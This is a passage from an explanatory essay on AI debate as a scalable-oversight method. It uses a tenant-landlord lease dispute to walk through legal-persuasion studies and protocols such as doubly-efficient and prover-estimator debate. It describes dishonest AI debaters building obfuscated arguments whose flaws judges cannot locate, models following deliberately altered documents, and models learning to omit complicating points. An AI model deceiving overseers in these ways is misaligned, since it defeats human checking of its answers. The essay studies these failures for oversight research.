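They also had GPT-4o argue against itself, and GPT-5.1 against itself, with only one side seeing the summary. Four judges decided these trials. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but its share of wins was only 51% to 68%. The judges probably read the same pairs of arguments, so the eight results are not independent, but the legal points still seem to have had some effect.

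Comparing countries also suggests this. Models tend to know more US law than Irish law, and they were more persuadable on the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. If knowing the law makes a judge respond more to an advocate's skill, some of that skill must lie in the legal content. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from the cases themselves.

The wording of a rule seemed to persuade judges more than its purpose did. Arguments based mainly on the legal text won more often than those based mainly on purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument 36% of the time, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. Suttle and Lillis warn against concluding that appeals to purpose are a mistake, since an advocate with a weak case on the wording may have no other argument. A model classified the arguments, and its labels are unreliable.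 In a sample of 50 arguments, its label for the main argument matched the reference label only half the time.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a court. They agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa = 0.12). Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The model judges may have been responding to something that the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed so little that it is hard to say what a judge should have found persuasive.

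The results have two limitations. All the judges were models, and Suttle and Lillis leave the comparison with lawyers and court judges to later research. The cases also had no agreed answer, so when the verdict changed with the advocate, neither verdict was necessarily wrong, and a better advocate may sometimes have led the judge to a better decision. In an easy case, a competent judge should reach the same verdict whoever argues it.

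There is some direct evidence that presentation also affects people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, and changes in one side's style of argument shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### Opposing lawyers and opposing experts

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied the effects of opposing advocates. They compared *adversarial* procedure, in which a lawyer for each side gathers and presents the evidence, with *inquisitorial* procedure, in which a neutral investigator does so. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) collects much of this work.

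In one experiment, participants first received information that made them expect a certain verdict. Those who then heard opposing lawyers relied less on that expectation than those who heard a neutral presentation. This supports the idea that an opponent can help a reader who has already begun to believe the AI.

In another experiment, law students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. When the first facts went against their client, lawyers representing one side kept searching harder than neutral investigators did. The tenant needs that persistence from someone looking for an overlooked exception. But it also made the evidence the judge saw more evenly balanced than the full set of facts. If the tenant is plainly entitled to leave, a diligent model arguing for the landlord may similarly make the case look close.

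Thibaut and Walker later argued that adversarial procedure was better for dividing things fairly between people with conflicting interests, and that a neutral procedure was better for finding the truth. An overseer mostly wants the truth, so their work doesn't fully support debate.

Disputes between expert witnesses are closer to the overseer's situation, because jurors have to assess reasoning they aren't trained in. In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court treated opposing expert testimony as a safeguard against bad science. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies run to find out why the safeguard had not worked in earlier research.

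In a mock trial from that line of research, jurors read testimony from a defence expert whose research was either sound or flawed. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert. This second testimony made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at noticing flawed research. They also convicted more often, since the testimony they now doubted had helped the defendant. It made no difference whether the prosecution expert discussed the defence expert's methods.

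This is a clear case of distrusting arguments without telling the sound ones from the unsound ones. The same could happen to the tenant if the landlord's model attacks step 5 and the tenant concludes only that both models are unreliable.

Some experiments look more encouraging. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 jurors, a prosecution expert gave invalid testimony comparing hairs. When a defence expert explained the testimony's limitations, jurors learned about them and acquitted more often. Instructions from the judge did not affect verdicts. But all the jurors heard invalid testimony, so the experiment can't show whether a defence expert would have made them doubt valid testimony just as much.

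The content of the objection also matters. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) had 1,716 adults eligible for jury service consider a case with fingerprint evidence. The defence expert either explained that fingerprint comparison can go wrong in general, testified that this print was unsuitable for comparison, or testified that it did not come from the defendant. All three rebuttals changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two with new findings about the print were more effective than the general explanation.

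A specific objection can be more useful than a general warning, as it was when model judges received a counterexample to a program. But the mock jurors could not examine the fingerprint, so a false finding might have persuaded them just as well. The effect on the jurors also depended on whether they worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. The tenant's verdict might also depend on whether the tenant fears owing rent more than spending the winter in a cold flat.

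The opposing side also has to notice the flaw. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* asks whether lawyers know enough about good science to cross-examine an expert effectively, or to realise they need their own expert. A tenant who writes the instructions for the landlord's model has the same difficulty. Telling it to attack step 3 would direct it away from an exception the tenant has never heard of.

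### When the reader falls back on authority

People who can't follow an argument may judge it by who is making it. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex the expert's testimony was and how impressive their credentials were.

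Cooper and colleagues found that when testimony was highly complex, jurors were persuaded more by the expert with stronger credentials. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on its content, and credentials had little effect. The experiment was small, with about 13 people for each combination of credentials and complexity, but the result is plausible. It suggests that an advocate with impressive authority and a weak argument could gain by making the argument harder to follow.

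An AI has no academic credentials, but it can cite courts and statutes. These citations are useful if the tenant reads the sources, but they work more like credentials if the tenant only notices how many there are. The tenant might rely more on content if both models had to give a short explanation in plain language, with one source for each disputed step. A short explanation could also leave out a qualification that matters, so the tenant would still need the full arguments.

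A model that decides in the person's place can also be misled. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the genuine legal documents. With documents altered to mislead it, it answered 14.0% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

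The prompt allowed the models to disregard documents that seemed misleading. They could often answer correctly without any document but followed the altered one anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may follow altered documents less often. A tenant using a model as judge is better off giving it the statute from an official source than relying on an advocate's quotations.

### What legal training changes

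A reader can also make mistakes that no advocate caused. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, tested whether political values affect how people apply ambiguous statutes. They asked 253 US state court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to imagine being a court judge and decide two cases.

One case was about a rule against leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert near the Mexican border and meant to refill them. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping people who were crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that the defendants were construction workers building a border fence. Kahan and colleagues considered this difference irrelevant to whether the containers were junk or debris.

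The public's judgments depended heavily on who was accused of breaking the rule. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found that the aid workers had broken it, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% found that the aid workers had broken it and 74% found that the construction workers had.

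The other case was about a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. The officer knew the information was confidential but did not know a law banned the leak, and participants had to decide whether not knowing the law was a defence. Kahan and colleagues varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion. The effect on the public was smaller but followed the same pattern.

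Across the two cases, the irrelevant detail changed the chance that a member of the public would find a violation by an estimated 22 percentage points in the direction their values predicted. The estimate for court judges was 5 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error of 12, so they showed no sign of the same bias, and neither did the lawyers. Law students were biased, though less than the public. Most court judges and lawyers agreed on the answer to each case, although the wording was ambiguous.

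Kahan and colleagues explain this with *situation sense*, a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. On this account, training and experience teach lawyers to recognise a type of case and pay attention to the features that matter for it. The benefit did not extend beyond law, since the same court judges were divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana. A surgeon's training is therefore unlikely to protect much against irrelevant details in an argument about tenancy law.

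The experiment varied the parties, not the quality of the arguments, so it doesn't show that court judges can resist a skilled lawyer. The judges' agreement also doesn't prove that they were right. But the experiment identifies an easy way for an advocate to influence a non-expert. An AI arguing for the tenant could mention that the landlord owns forty flats, or that the tenant has a new baby. Both facts might be true, and a lay reader might not realise that neither affects whether a text message is written notice.

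### When competition should reveal the truth

Economists have worked out conditions under which a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who care only about winning. In the best-known analysis, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Even a single interested party may have to reveal everything. Suppose each landlord has an engineer's report that rates the boiler from 0 to 100, with all ratings equally common, and can choose whether to show it. If a judge assumed that a landlord who withheld the report had an average boiler, rated 50, every landlord with a higher rating would show the report. The withheld ratings would then average 25, so landlords with ratings above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only landlords with the worst boilers have any reason to stay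 silent, and the judge can treat silence as an admission that the boiler is bad.

This reasoning works only if the judge knows that the report exists. A housing lawyer can ask why an argument doesn't mention the refused service visit, but a tenant who doesn't know that refusing access matters won't find the omission suspicious.

Competition can help a less sophisticated decision-maker. Milgrom and Roberts showed that if well-informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests, one of them will gain from revealing the evidence that corrects a wrong decision. In the lease case, the landlord's model would quote the section on refused access.

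*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, asks why anyone would use two partisan advocates instead of one neutral investigator. Their answer is about the effort of looking for evidence. In their model, rewards can depend only on the decision, and evidence for both sides cancels out, leaving things as they are.

Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds 60% of the time. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a change will earn it 60% of the time by searching on one side only. Searching on both sides produces evidence for exactly one side

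2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of the time. The extra search takes more work and reduces the investigator's chance of a bonus, so the investigator has no reason to do it. Now suppose there are two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only when their own side wins. If both search, each wins 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Both therefore have a reason to look, provided that the bonus is large enough.

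Training could give an AI model an incentive similar to a bonus. If people prefer a clear answer to one with good points on both sides, a model may learn not to look for the point that would complicate its answer. A separate model instructed to find that point would not have the same reason to avoid it.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for a non-expert. Milgrom and Roberts assume that nobody can fake evidence, but a model can invent a quotation or misdescribe a case. The tenant can check the text of a statute by looking it up. A claim about what courts usually decide is much harder to check, because no single document would prove or disprove it.

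The argument for competition also depends on the opponent having the relevant information. If the landlord's model has no information about the section on refused access, an incentive to win won't lead it to raise that section. This problem is more likely when the two sides are unevenly matched.

The decision-maker must also understand what the evidence proves. A non-expert can tell that an engineer's rating of 20 is worse than one of 80, but court decisions don't come with ratings. Even if both models showed the tenant every decision on text messages, quoted accurately and in full, the tenant would still have to judge which ones resemble their own case.

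## Arguments too long to check step by step

A careful version of the boiler argument would be longer than six steps. It might explain why the 14 days run from when the tenant sent the text, and what exactly happened on the day of the refused visit. Suppose that makes eight steps, that the tenant judges each one correctly 90% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that all eight judgments are right is

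0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so the tenant will probably misjudge at least one step. To get all eight right 90% of the time, the tenant would have to judge each step correctly 98.7% of the time. (Without independence, the chance of a perfect score could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is higher when one misunderstanding causes several mistakes together.)

Strict checking errs mostly by rejecting correct arguments. A tenant who accepts an argument only if every step looks right will accept a fully correct one 43% of the time. The tenant will accept an argument with one bad step only if they miss that step and judge the other seven correctly, which happens about 5% of the time.

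### Letting a critic choose the step

Suppose a critic names the faulty step if the argument has one, and a sound step if it doesn't. The tenant checks only the step the critic names.

| | Accepts a right argument | Accepts an argument with one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant checks all eight steps | 43% | 5% |
| Critic always finds the bad step | 90% | 10% |
| Critic finds the bad step half the time | 90% | 50% |

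A perfect critic makes the tenant far better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. A critic that finds the flaw half the time barely improves that ability. Compared with working alone, the tenant accepts ten times as many wrong arguments, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong arguments grows only from 38 points to 40.

The calculation also assumes that the tenant still judges the named step correctly 90% of the time while two models argue about it. Liu and colleagues, who studied debates about detective stories, note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The 90% figure is optimistic, since people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 58% of the time after a debate. If the flaw is a missing exception, the critic also has to supply that exception.

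### Narrowing a large argument to one claim

Irving and colleagues wanted to apply this idea to arguments far too large for anyone to write out. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below, say, a million. One model gives the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks that.

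The debate is short because it follows only one path through the argument. Each side has to pick its best point and loses if it switches to another. The landlord's model loses little by choosing one objection, provided that it can identify the strongest, because one missing element defeats the tenant's claim. Lawyers would find this restriction odd, since they often argue both that there was no written notice and that, even if there was, 14 days had not passed.

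Irving and colleagues put the idea in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Let H be the judge's procedure for answering a question q. A judge working alone computes H(q). With one adviser, the answer is yes if some argument x makes the judge say yes, written ∃x H(q, x). With two debaters it becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

which means that there is an opening argument such that, for every reply, there is an answer to that reply, and so on, and the judge ends up saying yes. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the work takes exponentially many steps.

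The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent has to identify which half contains the wrong count, and a real model may fail to do so.

### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could only say that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

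Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a huge number that a quick test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of the two claims is false, but if an opponent could always tell which one, they could also find the factors, which is much harder than showing that they exist. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would cause trouble, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The two sides' arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.

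The judge can't reject every argument that an opponent says has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a few random steps will probably miss the flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time. The honest physics arguments were also hard to check. Two of them already ran to 20 or 30 claims when only partly written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

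Barnes and Christiano conclude that such debates can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search, or would fail only if many steps were wrong. They add that experts can have good reason to be 90% sure of many more answers than they can justify in steps a lay person could verify. For example, a housing lawyer may be fairly sure, from how local courts have treated tenants for years, that a text message won't count. The lawyer could be right without having a short argument to give.

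### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making one side write out the whole argument. Its motivating example is an AI that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying experts to read every draft is too expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account of the same work, adds the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but gained enormous power through key phrases in New York laws he drafted. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice these phrases, but in a debate, an equally skilled opponent would point them out.

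The basic protocol is simple:

1. One model writes out every step in a form that a person could judge.
2. The other model names one step that it considers wrong.
3. A person judges that step. If it is wrong, the second model wins, and otherwise the first does.

The name *doubly-efficient* means that both the models and the person do less work. The honest model can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The person makes a fixed number of judgments, however long the argument is.

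In symbols, let L be the set of questions whose true answer is yes. Model A argues for yes, B argues for no, and V is the judge. For two constants with c > ½ > s, the protocol must satisfy

- if x ∈ L and A is honest, P(V says yes) ≥ c, whatever B does
- if x ∉ L and B is honest, P(V says yes) ≤ s, whatever A does.

If solving the problem takes T steps and S units of memory, the models need O(T log T) steps, the judge needs O(S log T), and the judge asks for O(1) human judgments. (O means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a fixed number.)

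These guarantees assume that the argument consists of steps a person can judge, and that the person's judgment of each step is correct by definition. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an *oracle*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also uses an oracle, which answers every question yes or no. An overseer without legal training is a poor oracle for legal questions.

Writing out every step can also take too long. A model may reach an answer through a shortcut that would take a person millions of steps to follow. If the model writes out only its short version and expands whichever step the opponent disputes, the problem of obfuscated arguments can recur, because the opponent may know that one step is wrong without knowing which. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols that use a single model and so need no opponent. These protocols also have access to an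 oracle.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work more exactly. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer. If s simple logical operations are enough to compute the answer, then

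DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

One model writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which of the s operations it points to, then three more bits for that operation's claimed result and its two inputs. For about a million operations, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them. The main theorem is that debate can settle a problem with the judge reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra advice allowed for each question length.

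Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading. The measure also counts every bit equally. Checking that "true and false" comes out as "false" takes a moment, while a housing lawyer might need an afternoon to work out whether a text message counts as written notice, yet each answer is a single bit.

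### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are too long to write out. In its protocol, one model, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to each combination of answers to those claims, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a smaller claim, challenges its probability as too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. At the end, a person judges the last claim.

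Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to attack one claim and will usually pick a true one. The estimator can instead estimate that exactly one claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover can't gain much by challenging this, because whichever claim it picks is probably true, and the estimate for a true claim is off by only 10 percentage points.

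The trouble is that a dishonest estimator can say the same about ten true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims can't do much damage to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

whenever the answer to each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε. A low ρ is good. With d levels of splitting, the expected reward for the prover satisfies

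- honest prover with a stable argument: reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹
- any prover: reward ≤ P(its answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where the estimator can make η smaller by doing more work. Ignoring η, a prover that is right 60% of the time gets at most 60% of what an honest one can get, so training should favour honesty. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

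Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that legal arguments will often be stable, like scientific conclusions that draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, which has ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The comparison may fit a factual dispute with a dozen witnesses, but it doesn't fit a list of elements, all of which must be met. The lease rule has four conditions, counting the absence of the exception. If one of them, chosen at random, fails, each answer has a 25% chance of changing but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is again 4. With q conditions, ρ = q. The protocol is more efficient than ordinary recursive debate only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it has no advantage here.

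By the same definition, an argument that the rule does *not* apply is much more stable. If notice is the only condition that fails, the conclusion changes only when the answer about notice changes, and ρ = 1. So the protocol suits the landlord's side of the case better than the tenant's, at least at the level of elements.

The estimator's workload is another limit, because it contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about 4,000 for four smaller claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so it doesn't let a tenant who reads one debate conclude that the winner was right.

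### When the checker makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* lets the person make mistakes. In its protocol, a person questions a single model and runs a series of checks, rejecting the claim as soon as one fails. Two numbers describe each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check properly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

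q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model answers. If the model responds adequately with probability at least a each time, and n passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (ac)ⁿ.

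Random checks are a poor substitute for a critic that can find the flaw. The paper's main example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule fails one requirement and the organiser checks a requirement at random, the schedule passes 99% of the time. With c = 0.9 and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The guarantee for a good schedule is then at most 0.9³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. For the eight-step lease argument, the same formula gives 26 checks, which is more work than going through every step three times.

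Splitting a check into smaller ones can still help if each is easy enough. In a matrix multiplication example with assumed error rates, a person who does the whole calculation might accept a wrong result 6.2% of the time. Five small randomised checks reduce that to 3.3%, while a correct result passes at least 91% of the time.

Experiments on splitting an argument among several judges are less encouraging. The paper cites 2020 work by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

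The paper also reports tests in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted without change 67% of the initial answers that were right and 15% of those that were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test written to challenge leading models, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. No people took part, but a tenant questioning an AI about housing law may be in a similar position to Haiku on the harder test.

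### Where the lease argument stops dividing

The elements of a rule fit these models well, because a critic can direct the tenant to a single failed condition. Splitting the conditions further works for a while:

| Condition | Smaller claims the tenant can check | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days without repair | When the tenant sent the text, and that nobody came | When the period starts |
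| Written notice | What the text said | Whether a text counts as writing |
| Uninhabitable | How cold the flat was, and what other heating it had | Whether that is bad enough |
| Tenant did not cause the damage | What happened on the day of the refused visit | Whether refusing a service counts as causing the failure |

The right-hand column is mostly legal classification, and splitting these questions further doesn't always make them easier. Suppose courts decide whether a home is uninhabitable by weighing the temperature, how long the problem lasted, the other heating available and who lives there. The tenant can settle each fact separately, but whether the home is cold enough to be uninhabitable may depend on the other facts. Prover-estimator debate needs a fixed procedure that computes the conclusion from the smaller claims, and nobody has one for this kind of weighing. A person could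 do the weighing as a last step, but they would still have to answer the original question, with only the facts settled.

A chain of analogies can be worse than an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that someone could find in principle. An AI might argue that a fax is like a letter, an email is like a fax, a message in a tenants' app is like an email, and a text is like a message in an app. If courts accept letters and reject texts, the landlord's model can detect that the chain is flawed. But there may be no single bad link to identify, because small differences have added up.

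The claim that no exception applies looks easier to check, because the landlord's model can refute it by naming one that does. If the statute has 300 sections, the tenant's model could write out 300 claims, one for each section, that the section contains no exception covering the tenant. A good opponent would immediately pick out the section on refused access. Without a good opponent, random checks at the same error rates as in the schedule example would take about 1,000 passes. The list would also leave out exceptions that courts have created and those that arise only when two sections are read together.

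Some of the remaining questions may have no agreed answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes contested judgments. Doubly-efficient debate can handle human judgments that vary, but its definitions require the full procedure to output yes more than two thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no. If housing lawyers split 55 to 45 on text messages and the case depends on that question, the case falls between those thresholds and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

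Even where there is an agreed answer, the guarantees depend on who judges the last step. If the tenant does, a perfect debate leads to the conclusion the tenant would reach by judging every step, even if that conclusion rests on a misreading of a legal term that most lay people share. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors like this could let a dishonest debater win. If a housing lawyer judges the last step, the debate leads to the conclusion the lawyer would reach, and the lawyer may have to answer only one question.
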